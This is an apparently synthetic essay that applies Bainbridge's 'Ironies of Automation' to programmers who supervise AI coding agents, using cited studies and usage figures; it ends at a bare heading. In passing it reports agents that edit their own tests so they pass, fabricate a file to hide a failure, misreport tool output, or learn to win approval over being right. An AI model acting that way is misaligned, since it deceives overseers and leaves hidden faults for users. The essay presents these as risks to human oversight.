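# Ironies of automation and the programmers who supervise coding agents

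## What Bainbridge argued in 1983

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a job and a person remains responsible for the rest. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) named them in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper in the control engineering journal *Automatica*. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial plants. She argued that automating a process can increase the human operator's difficulties. The machine takes over the routine work that kept the operator competent, but the operator still has to step in when the machine fails.

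Bainbridge used "irony" specifically to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what anyone would expect, such as needing a more skilled operator after automating than before. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it more harshly as a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to solve.

Many programmers have recently taken on a job that looks much like the operator's. They give tasks to coding agents, AI systems that plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until they judge the task done. The programmer supervises, which means setting the agent's task, watching it work, approving or rejecting its actions and results, and taking responsibility for the outcome. Whether the ironies also apply to these programmers depends on details of the 1983 argument that short summaries tend to omit.

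The paper's timing explains some of its tone. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, places it in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operator error emerged as one of the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why this would backfire. Strauch reports that by November 2016 Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her paper, compared with 564 citing an earlier influential paper by Wiener and Curry on flight-deck automation.

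### The operator's job

A process operator kept a slow, complicated industrial process within limits, usually from a control room. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) describes one such job in detail, sharing out electricity among five steel-melting furnaces. The electricity board allowed the steelworks a fixed amount of electricity each half-hour and charged heavily for any excess, but the works made the most steel by using the whole allowance. Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, in which some stages used a lot of power and others used none. The five furnaces were usually at different stages.

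The operator made only nine or ten control actions an hour. Most of the work was thinking ahead. If the furnaces were drawing too much power early in the half-hour, the right response might be to do nothing, because one of them was about to finish a stage that used a lot of power and the total would correct itself. To know this, the operator had to keep track of what each furnace was doing and what it would do next. He updated this knowledge by mentally reviewing the furnaces whenever the process was running smoothly.

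She learned this by having experienced operators and university students think aloud while they ran a computer simulation of the job. Beginners at first reacted to each error after it had appeared, and only slowly learned to allow for coming events. The operators and students differed in what they said, but measures of how they used the controls showed little difference. When a process needs so few actions, a log of those actions can show very little of a person's skill.

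In 1974, when computers were already taking over many such processes, she noted that plants might keep their operators to monitor the controls and handle situations nobody had programmed for. The 1983 paper is about what happens to those operators.

### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge began with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove the operator from the system. She saw two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She conceded that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them, so the claim rests largely on her word. The second irony, which the rest of the paper develops, is that the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody planned these tasks as a job. She called them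 "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

In practice, the operator is left with two tasks, monitoring and takeover. The operator checks that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, calls someone more experienced or takes over. Taking over means diagnosing and fixing by hand what the automation was handling. Bainbridge discussed takeover first because monitoring requires much of the same knowledge.

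### Why takeover fails

When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level by hand, he makes very few adjustments and the output gets there smoothly and quickly. An inexperienced operator repeatedly overshoots in both directions, so the output swings around the target. They differ mostly in gain and timing, that is, how far to move a control and when. These refinements are the first skills a person loses when he stops practising, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become inexperienced at controlling it.

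An operator whose skills have faded has to wait and see what each action does, where a practised one would know in advance. When the response looks wrong, he can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged his last action. Correcting his own clumsiness adds to his workload. These problems arise at the worst time, because the automation hands over control when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the person taking over needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. She cited several studies for the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators, but she stated without citation that skills fade, as something her readers would accept.

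Bainbridge distinguished two kinds of knowledge that an operator needs to diagnose a fault. One is long-term knowledge of how the system behaves. When no procedure covers a situation, the operator has to invent a strategy, and doing that well requires an adequate understanding of the process. Someone who mostly monitors a machine has trouble building and keeping that understanding. People more easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge asked her readers to think of any school subject they had passed an exam in and not thought about since. People also acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom theory without practical exercises is no substitute, because trainees have no framework to fit it into and so won't understand much of it, and they won't remember much of it either.

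Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of Bainbridge's day. There was "some concern", she wrote, that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. This is her most important point for long-term workforce planning. If so, a plant can look safe for as long as its first supervisors stay, and nothing in its daily running will show that new operators are no longer acquiring those skills.

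The other kind of knowledge is working storage, her term for the operator's current picture of what the system is doing and will do next. It differs from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. In the furnace study, she drew each of the operator's mental routines with a box at its head for the routine's latest result. The operator used that result if it was good and redid the work if it was missing or doubtful. So he carried in his head a set of conclusions and predictions, ready for the next decision, and often relied on them without checking the dials again. This could mislead him. For example, he might cut the power at a moment he had worked out earlier, even though another furnace had since changed stage and made the cut unnecessary.

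Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. She reported this as a working habit and offered no measurements, but it strongly suggests that someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system, without that preparation, must act on minimal information. They cannot base decisions on a wide knowledge of the plant until they have had time to check and think.

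### Why monitoring fails

Bainbridge argued that the job is not easy even for an operator who only has to watch and call the supervisor when something looks wrong, because the supervisor has not been practising either.

Laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot sustain attention to a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor well anything that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for the task, but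 may be just as poor at noticing changes in the others.

An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal while the fault grows, and by the time a trend shows, the process may be beyond control. Similarly, a heating system can mask an open window by burning more and more fuel to keep the temperature steady.

Bainbridge saw a more serious problem that closer attention could not solve. The automatic system is installed because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is doing the job well. When a designer can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, takes more dimensions into account and applies the criteria more accurately, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look "acceptable".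 But if the computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. For a person to follow the details, the computer would have to make its decisions by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

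Bainbridge also considered how the job affects the people who do it, though some later readers have treated the paper as only about skill and attention. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Part of having a skill is knowing that one could take over if required. Without that knowledge, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and operators have no chance to acquire or keep the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

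Bainbridge noted that these points together create a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could do. Her argument is consistent with experiments from the same period by Wickens and Kessel, cited by Strauch, in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one.

Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience controlling and thinking about the process in their normal work. As the automation improves, they get little of that experience, but the rare failure still needs a person who can handle it. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. To maintain operators' skills, she suggested short spells of manual control in each shift or, if that isn't possible,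 practice on a simulator.

### The conditions she attached

Bainbridge thought the severity of the problems with either automatic or manual control depends on how predictable the process is. If designers could foresee everything a plant might do, they could automate the responses, and the operator would rarely need to intervene. Human operators are needed to handle unfamiliar events, which trainers can't put into a simulator.

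The speed of a failure matters as much. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, no operator can respond in time, even one who knows the plant's exact current state, and only a reliable automatic response will do. Manual intervention becomes realistic if the plant can be left alone for several minutes while someone works out what is happening. Between these extremes, well-practised reactions can give the operator more time. Bainbridge's examples were a pressurised-water reactor for the fast case and an aircraft for the slower one.

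When shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine can stop itself, which removes much of the takeover problem. An aircraft in flight cannot do this, nor can a plant that is too complex or expensive to halt. Bainbridge also listed other factors, including the size of the process, how often it or its controls fail, how much the product and surroundings vary, and the qualities of the operator.

Bainbridge accepted that manual control is not always better. She reported a study by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. On her closing page, she wrote that humans can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, a point that people who quote the paper seldom repeat. Humans are less effective under time pressure, so much of her argument depends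 on how much time they have.

### From control room to coding agent

Code completion, the older form of AI help for programmers, predicts the next piece of code while the programmer types. The programmer reads each suggestion, accepts or rejects it, and goes on writing. A coding agent works in a loop, which Willison (2025) describes from the user's side. A skilled person sets a clear task. The agent writes code, runs it, inspects the result, and edits and tries again if there are errors. It may also search for related code or look up documentation. It continues until it reaches a loosely defined "done" state or gets stuck, and then the skilled person reviews the work. Willison added that, with the tools available in June 2025, this person almost always found the work unsatisfactory and had to prompt again.

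*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the two kinds of tool. It describes agents as breaking a complex goal into parts, choosing and running outside tools, and refining their own output with minimal human oversight. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) directly compares how developers use copilots and agents, and treats the move to agents as an increase in automation. Bainbridge was writing about this kind of change, since a programmer using an agent no longer performs the intermediate steps.

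*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examines what programmers do when they supervise coding agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects and had each draw a diagram of the work. The study builds fairly directly on Sheridan's account of how people supervise aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and it identifies seven stages. The developer plans the task, monitors the agent or simply waits, and then reviews the finished work. If something is wrong, the developer either instructs the agent again, which the paper calls teaching, or fixes the problem manually. Some developers then update the standing instructions and project notes that guide the agent next time.

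Sheridan's scheme has no stage for waiting. While waiting, one developer planned and handed out another task, and a second did other work or watched YouTube. Manual fixes were often small edits that the developer found quicker to make than to explain, so the stage for manual fixes covers more than takeovers as defined here, in which the person has to diagnose the problem as well as repair it.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner's weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another had a backlog of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) because the agents produced code faster than people could review it. The paper also cites Balepur and colleagues, who found that agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most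 of the advantage disappeared when the same people had to extend the work without the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more that they had approved code they did not fully understand, though this correlation doesn't show which came first.

Writers on software have compared people who supervise AI agents to plant operators. *AI and the ironies of automation*, for instance, applies the 1983 paper to office work where AI agents do the job and a human monitors them. The table below pairs each irony with its nearest counterpart in supervising a coding agent. These pairs are only analogies, and some may prove much closer than others.

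| In the control room | With a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The designer automates what he or she can specify, and the operator gets an arbitrary remainder. | The programmer keeps what the agent cannot settle: stating the goal and its limits, judging the result against the intent, repairing what further prompting does not repair. |
| Control skill fades without use. | A programmer who seldom writes or debugs code by hand gets slower and less sure at both, and needs both when the agent is stuck. |
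| Long-term knowledge grows only through use and feedback. | Programmers learn how a codebase behaves by changing it and seeing what breaks. The agent now makes many of the changes. |
| Automated plants ride on the skills of former manual operators. | Today's experienced supervisors learned by writing code themselves. People who start out with agents may not. |
| Working storage takes a quarter to half an hour to build. | After a spell of waiting, the programmer lacks a current picture of what the agent changed and why, and has to build one before fixing anything. |
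| Vigilance fails after about half an hour. | A long run gives the programmer little to react to. Some of the developers in the study by Park and colleagues turned to other things. |
| A person cannot check in real time a machine that decides faster and better. | The agent writes code faster than the programmer can read it, hence the review backlogs in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*. |
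| Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. | An agent may modify its own tests, so that they pass while the fault remains. |
| The job is boring and responsible, and gives no practice in what the responsibility requires. | The programmer answers for code that he or she did not write and, as some developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* acknowledged, did not fully understand. |
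| The most successful automation may need the most operator training. | The more rarely an agent needs rescuing, the less practice its supervisor gets at rescuing it, and the more of that practice an employer has to arrange on purpose. |

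## Checking whether the argument applies to a software team

Bainbridge's argument does not apply to every job in which a person supervises a machine. It depends on several things being true at once. For a team that uses coding agents, they come down to five conditions:

1. People on the team remain answerable for the software.
2. They no longer do the routine work that the agent has taken over.
3. Failures that need a person are rare but serious.
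4. The agent cannot repair those failures itself.
5. Repairing them takes skill that people get and keep only through practice.

The argument applies only if all five conditions hold. If nobody is answerable, nobody needs the skill. Programmers who still write and debug plenty of code stay in practice, and so do those who often have to fix the agent's failures. If the agent can repair its own failures, nobody has to take over, and if the repairs take little skill, anyone can do them. When one of these conditions is clearly false for a team, its programmers may still have a tiring job or a long review queue, but remedies for skill loss won't help with that.

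### Earlier applications to programming

Researchers applied Bainbridge's paper to programming before coding agents were common. In *Ironies of Programming Automation*, McCabe, Björkman and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot study in which novice programmers used language models to understand and write code, and argued that Bainbridge's ironies also appear in this work. Novices have little skill to lose, so a pilot like this cannot test whether experienced programmers' skills decay, and is more relevant to whether newcomers learn.

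Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, made a much fuller comparison. They reviewed user studies of AI tools alongside decades of research on automation, and identified four ways people lose productivity. Users move from producing work to evaluating it. They take on new chores, such as writing prompts and adapting the output. Suggestions interrupt them. And automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, partly because of the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described. In one experiment they cite, programmers using GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some said they could not intuit where a bug might be because they had not written the code.

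This evidence is about completion tools. Their users still wrote much of the code, so they stayed in practice, but they lost time and understanding. Programmers who use an agent mostly avoid the interruptions, since they are no longer typing, but they must evaluate larger pieces of work.

Two later essays discuss agents, and both rely on reasoning more than measurement. Reinbold's *Ironies of Agentic AI* (2025) predicts that failures will come at the edge of what the AI can do, where people who have been out of the loop are weakest. In the two-part *AI and the ironies of automation*, Uwe Friedrichsen thinks the loss of skill is not visible yet because people have only recently started using agents and still do a lot of work themselves.

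Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than any of these in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge's claim was narrower. She thought operators lose skill because they stop doing the work, so someone who supervises agents in the morning and programs by hand in the afternoon need not lose much.

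### Testing each condition

Responsibility for the result is the easiest condition to check, and it holds almost everywhere. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes engineers who increasingly design the conditions under which agents program but are still responsible for the quality of the result. In Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*, Nadia Rinsky of the toolmaker JetBrains says that developers and their companies remain responsible too. She adds that people can hand more of an early prototype to an agent, while a critical service might need a person to review every change closely. A team can check who must approve a change and who gets called when the service goes down. The rest of the argument hardly matters for a team that throws its prototypes away after a week.

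How much routine work programmers have given up depends on what is counted. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. The article also cites a Sonar survey whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September.

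Other counts are much lower. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million open-source repositories, where the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) analyses records from 718 firms. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which relays a press report on the study, 95% of the firms had introduced agents, but agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests (pull requests) as of March 2026.

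All of these shares are rising, but they are a poor guide to how much practice programmers have lost, because total output is growing too. Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September, about six times as many as in March. Pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September, based on calculations from Rojas's numbers. GitHub treats its count of agents as a minimum, so some of those were also agents' work, and new users may have opened others. Even so, the agents' share could rise to 40% on a team whose programmers still write as much code as before.

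How programmers spend their time is a better measure. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% of respondents spent less time writing code. That figure doesn't measure how much less time they spent. A team can get its own number by counting the changes each member wrote or debugged by hand last month.

The third condition, that failures are rare but serious, is not yet true of many teams. Chen and Stratton found that after firms introduced agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. UA.News reports that this share nearly doubled. A team with frequent failures is roughly like Bainbridge's plant with frequent alarms. Its programmers get regular practice at finding faults, but less at fixing them if they send each one back to the agent.

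However, people get this practice only from failures they notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective but able to pass them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but when it passed, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced any evidence that could have revealed the fault, and some saw the evidence and misread it. The researchers set the tasks, and people may be more careful with code that they will have to maintain. But the result means that a team's count of failures can fall either because the agent has improved or because its mistakes are going unnoticed. Bug reports from users months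 later help the team tell which has happened.

How much it matters that programmers are out of practice depends on the product, and a team can judge this from its incident log. If the worst failure of the past year took up only an afternoon, the team can accept the loss of skill.

Coding agents repair many of their own failures, and if one gets stuck, the programmer can start a fresh run or try a different model. This works when something, such as a failed test, signals that the code is wrong. When a defect is silent, neither the agent nor the programmer has such a signal. The same is true when the agent has misunderstood the request, since it may write the wrong program and tests that it passes. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on real coding sessions that found mismatches between what developers intended and what agents interpreted, built or reported. Mitchell and colleagues cite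 experiments in which agents concealed a failure, for instance by fabricating a file.

A second agent acting as reviewer may catch some of this. By March 2026, 80% of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied used AI tools for code review, and UA.News reports that agents left 23.3% of review comments. Neither figure measures how many faults the agents caught. A team could find out more about its own case by giving each of its last dozen rescues to a fresh agent, with only the information that the programmer had at the start. Only the problems that the agent still cannot fix are relevant to the argument.

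The fifth condition, that rescue needs skill only practice can give, has the least direct evidence in software. The loss of understanding that Balepur and colleagues found concerns the particular code people had written with an agent. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their own coding skills were getting rusty, but that is only an impression.

Programmers' skills may also decay less than those of control-room operators. Reviewing code is much closer to writing it than watching a dial is to running a furnace. The reviewer follows the logic line by line and learns something about the codebase. Supervising agents also gives plenty of practice at describing things, and someone who describes a symptom well may get the agent to find the fault. Still, a reviewer who approves a change rarely hears whether that was the right decision, and so misses the feedback that Bainbridge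 thought necessary. Reading a finished change also gives no practice at tracing a symptom, such as a customer being charged twice, back to its cause.

### How a codebase differs from a plant

The biggest difference is time pressure. A good part of Bainbridge's argument depends on it, but most code review doesn't have to be finished within seconds. The code doesn't change while people read it, they can test it later, and they can usually go back to the previous version.

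Friedrichsen accepts that office work rarely has the deadlines of an industrial plant, but argues that companies create time pressure anyway. They adopt agents to go faster than people can. If a person has to understand everything the agents produce, the work slows to human speed, so the company will want that person to understand it faster than people can. He adds that many firms operate with a constant sense of urgency, and that people under stress are worse at deep analysis.

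This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. According to UA.News, the average time from submitting a merge request to merging it rose by 49% after the firms in Chen and Stratton's study introduced agents. Some of the increase was probably time spent waiting in a queue, but it doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving everything without checking it. Whether a software team has the same problem as a plant depends on whether its managers let the queue grow.

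Live outages do have deadlines. When a service stops taking payments at two in the morning, the programmer on call has minutes to respond, and may be looking at code that an agent wrote last week and a colleague approved. Bainbridge's condition about cheap shutdown has to be checked separately for the agent and the service. Stopping the coding agent costs almost nothing, but stopping the payment service it helped to build can be very expensive. A programmer who takes over from an agent in the middle of a task therefore has plenty of time to work out what happened, while one who takes over a failing service may have hardly any.

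Programmers are also worse off because a coding agent rebuilds the system they are supposed to understand, whereas an automatic controller opens and closes valves but leaves the pipes where they were. A plant operator with a perfect memory would still know the plant after five years of watching it, but a programmer with the same memory would be out of date within months unless they studied the changes. Rojas gives two figures from GitHub that suggest how much there is to study. About 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. New repositories that contain a configuration file for an agent have on average eight times as many commits (saved changes) as the average new repository. GitHub warns that this is only a correlation, and busy projects may be more likely to adopt agents.

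Friedrichsen observes that someone in charge of agents has to direct them as well as watch and intervene, which means telling them what to do, which pieces to take on and what to avoid. He treats this as an extra burden, because it is close to leading people and few programmers are trained to do that. It may also protect programmers a little, because a person who has to set a new goal every hour keeps thinking about what the software is for and is less likely to stop paying attention than one who watches a steady dial.

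### The objection from compilers

Programmers have lost a skill to automation before. They once wrote assembly language, in which each line is roughly one instruction to the processor, but compilers now produce those instructions from languages such as C. Most working programmers could not write much assembly by hand, and this has not led to disaster. Perhaps programmers will also lose the skill of writing C, again without disaster.

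*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) distinguishes tools such as compilers, which help a person do a task, from agents, which do the task themselves and return the result for review. This distinction explains why the two feel different to use, but it doesn't fully explain why compilers were safe.

Part of the reason is that compilers are normally deterministic. The same version produces the same result from the same program and settings, so a user who finds a fault can reproduce it and send the maintainers a short program that triggers it. Their fix then reaches everybody. After decades of such fixes, few programmers ever encounter a compiler bug. Generative models, as Simkute and colleagues point out, can produce different output for the same input. Running an agent again may not reproduce a strange mistake, and correcting the mistake in one team's code doesn't help other teams.

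The stable specification probably matters more. A definition of the C language sets out what each construct means, so a programmer can work out what a compiled program should do without reading the compiled code, and can establish whether the source code or the compiler is at fault. A request to an agent has no such definition. "Let customers cancel an order" leaves open what happens to an order that has already shipped, or to a half-finished refund, and many different programs would satisfy it. Making the agent deterministic would not solve this, because the team would just get the same one of those programs every time.

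Compilers and coding agents also differ in which text people go on editing. Programmers who use a C compiler edit the C, which completely states what the program does, rather than the compiler's output. They therefore keep practising in the language they will have to debug. With a coding agent, the team goes on changing the code the agent produced, and the request that produced it is usually too vague to replace it.

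Assembly skill survived among people who write compilers or program close to the hardware, because they use it at work. Other programmers stopped needing it. This is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, since ordinary programmers were never responsible for stepping in when the compiler failed. The objection is a good one wherever a team can specify a component exactly and check it automatically. A function that converts dates from one format to another nearly meets that condition, but a billing system doesn't, because it has exceptions and depends on half-remembered agreements with customers.

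### The objection that people will adapt

People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the mental effects of using agents are modest and will fade. Some of their replies are stronger than others.

They argue that the analogy fails because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and following a plan as it runs is harder than judging a document. This is fair for someone who approves an agent's actions one by one. But programmers do much of their supervision after the run, when they read a finished change, which is a lot like evaluating a document.

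They also point to self-reports of failing attention and declining ability, and to a study that found lower brain connectivity during essay writing in people who used a language model. Self-reports can't establish how much skill someone has lost. The essay study involved no code and no supervision, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that a person will be worse at it later.

Finally, they say that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They cite research in which improving models' reasoning made them more likely to make up tools or misreport a tool's output. But if agents change that fast, findings about how badly people supervised last year's agents will also go out of date.

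People adapt to what they get feedback on. Simkute and colleagues report that Copilot users, particularly experienced ones, eventually learned to dismiss its long suggestions, a nuisance they could see many times a day. But a reviewer learns nothing from a silent defect that surfaces six months later in somebody else's incident. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed examined the AI's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. This adaptation is sensible for the average piece of work, but it leaves the person less ready for the exception.

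Organisations can adapt even if individuals don't. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the share of employees who review code rose by 14%, according to UA.News. Friedrichsen mentions that "AI fixers" may emerge, people who maintain their skills by doing by hand what others leave to AI, and who step in when it fails. This resembles what happened with assembly language, and it could preserve general debugging skills. But a fixer from outside wouldn't know the current codebase, and an outage may leave no time to learn it.

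### The objection that better agents will need no rescue

Agents are improving quickly. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives this length as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

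These figures support the objection, but an agent with a horizon of 16 hours still fails half of METR's tasks of that length. As agents improve, a team will rarely have to rescue them if it keeps the tasks the same size. But if it hands over longer tasks as fast as the agents improve, rescues will stay common, and each will involve more code that nobody on the team wrote.

Friedrichsen gives two replies to the strong form of the objection, which holds that agents will need no rescue at all. Both are weaker than they look. He distrusts the investors and vendors who promise error-free language models, but their interest in saying so doesn't make them wrong. He also argues that language models will probably never be free of errors, but an agent doesn't have to be. Human programmers ship bugs too, as he admits in a footnote, and a company might reasonably accept an agent that ships fewer.

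Mitchell and colleagues reply to a slightly different claim, that alignment (training AI systems to do what people want) will make oversight obsolete. They say that claim relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable. Requiring a supervisor keeps someone answerable, but it doesn't mean the supervisor will have anything to repair. The point about undemonstrated advances also gets weaker with each new model. Their argument about training is stronger. If developers train agents on people's approval, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may become better at getting approval than at being right. Silent failures would then make up a larger share of the failures that remain. This is possible, but they don't show that it has happened with coding agents.

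Agents may eventually become so reliable that a team can stop worrying about rescuing them. Bainbridge's problem arises before then, when failures still happen but are rare enough for people to get out of practice. To see how quickly a team could reach that stage, suppose it gives its agents 200 tasks a month and one rescue in ten is of a kind nobody on the team has seen before.

| Share of tasks needing rescue | Rescues | Rescues of a new kind |
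|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 a month | 4 a month |
| 5% | 10 a month | 1 a month |
| 1% | 2 a month | 1 every five months |

At 20%, the team gets 40 cases a month, so nobody needs to arrange practice. When the rate falls to 1%, it gets two. If five programmers take turns, each rescues an agent about once every ten weeks and meets a new kind of failure about once every two years.

The example assumes that better agents cut familiar and unfamiliar failures equally. Friedrichsen expects that the cases still needing people will increasingly be unforeseen ones. This seems likely, because developers can train and test agents on failures they already know about. In the worst case, both remaining rescues each month would involve unfamiliar failures, and people would lose the 36 familiar ones they used to practise on.

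The team would still be much better off. If each rescue takes three hours, going from 40 rescues a month to 2 saves the team 114 hours a month. The team used to get its practice by doing those rescues, and would now have to set aside some of the saved hours for practice.

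## Dividing the work between programmer, agent and automatic checks

A team using coding agents can give each piece of work to an agent, a person, or an automatic check such as a test. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who automated whatever he could and left the rest to the operator. A software team divides its work anew for each task, so it has many chances to choose deliberately what its programmers keep.

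### What supervising consists of

The work to divide consists of the seven stages that Park and colleagues identified, from planning a task to updating the agent's standing instructions. In Sheridan's older scheme, a supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands for the machine. The developers in Park's study wrote their plans in ordinary language and the agents acted on them directly, so any gap in the plan was also a gap in the command. One participant said the agent fills such gaps by guessing, and the guesses only become visible at review.

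The researchers watched each developer for about 40 minutes. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, posted between May and August 2026. They collected 1,114 passages about supervising agents and sorted them by stage. About a third (366) were about review and 204 were about planning, while only 73 were about monitoring an agent as it ran and 40 about fixing its work by hand. People post about what interests or annoys them, so these counts don't measure how developers divide their working time. Most of the threads (70) came from a forum for users of one agent, Claude Code, and only six from a forum for experienced developers. Still, the counts suggest that these developers think of supervision mostly as something they do before and after a run.

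Throughout the work, developers tried to make the agent follow their intentions, hold the code to a higher standard than just working, and keep understanding a codebase they were no longer writing. Automatic checks can help enforce intent and quality. Understanding is harder to delegate, because an agent can summarize its changes but someone still has to understand the summary.

Some developers handed supervision over to agents, with one writing the code and a second sending it back until the second found nothing wrong. Others let agents remove the obvious mistakes and then reviewed the work themselves. Developers also kept some work entirely for themselves. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

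Many developers put their effort into the plan. They listed the files the agent could change, said what it should leave alone, and wrote one line defining when the task was done. One developer pointed out that an agent may overlook written instructions as its context fills up, and preferred hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. A hook can run the most relevant test after every edit, so that faults show up before the agent builds on them. These are developers' own accounts of arrangements they chose themselves. Park and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether more planning reduces correction, or whether handing review to agents improves the code.

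### Degrees of automation

Researchers who study people and machines use the term degree of automation for how much of a person's thinking a machine has taken over, which the seven stages don't measure. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four steps at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can do more or less within each step. When choosing an action, it might offer several options, pick one and proceed unless the person objects, or proceed without asking. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a step or takes on a later one.

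Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice. An AI tool could collect the relevant logs and code and work out that the program sends the payment request again whenever the network is slow. It could then propose that the payment service ignore repeated requests, make that change and test it. A coding agent normally does all of this in one run, but a programmer can stop it earlier by asking for only a diagnosis.

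Onnasch and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and how well people performed. While the automation worked, more of it generally meant better performance, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had had more automation tended to do worse, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

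These numbers measure how consistently performance fell as automation rose. A manager can't use them to estimate how far it fell, because the method recorded only whether the differences within each experiment were statistically significant.

Performance after a failure fell most sharply where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group. Still, the proposed explanation is plausible, since people have to follow the situation to choose actions well and can stop following it when the machine chooses for them.

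The researchers advised people to keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out where their ability to take over from the automation is a serious concern. If they are right, a programmer who chooses between an agent's proposed designs is better prepared to take over than one who only approves the result, but should probably also write some of the code.

### The contrary evidence from nuclear control rooms

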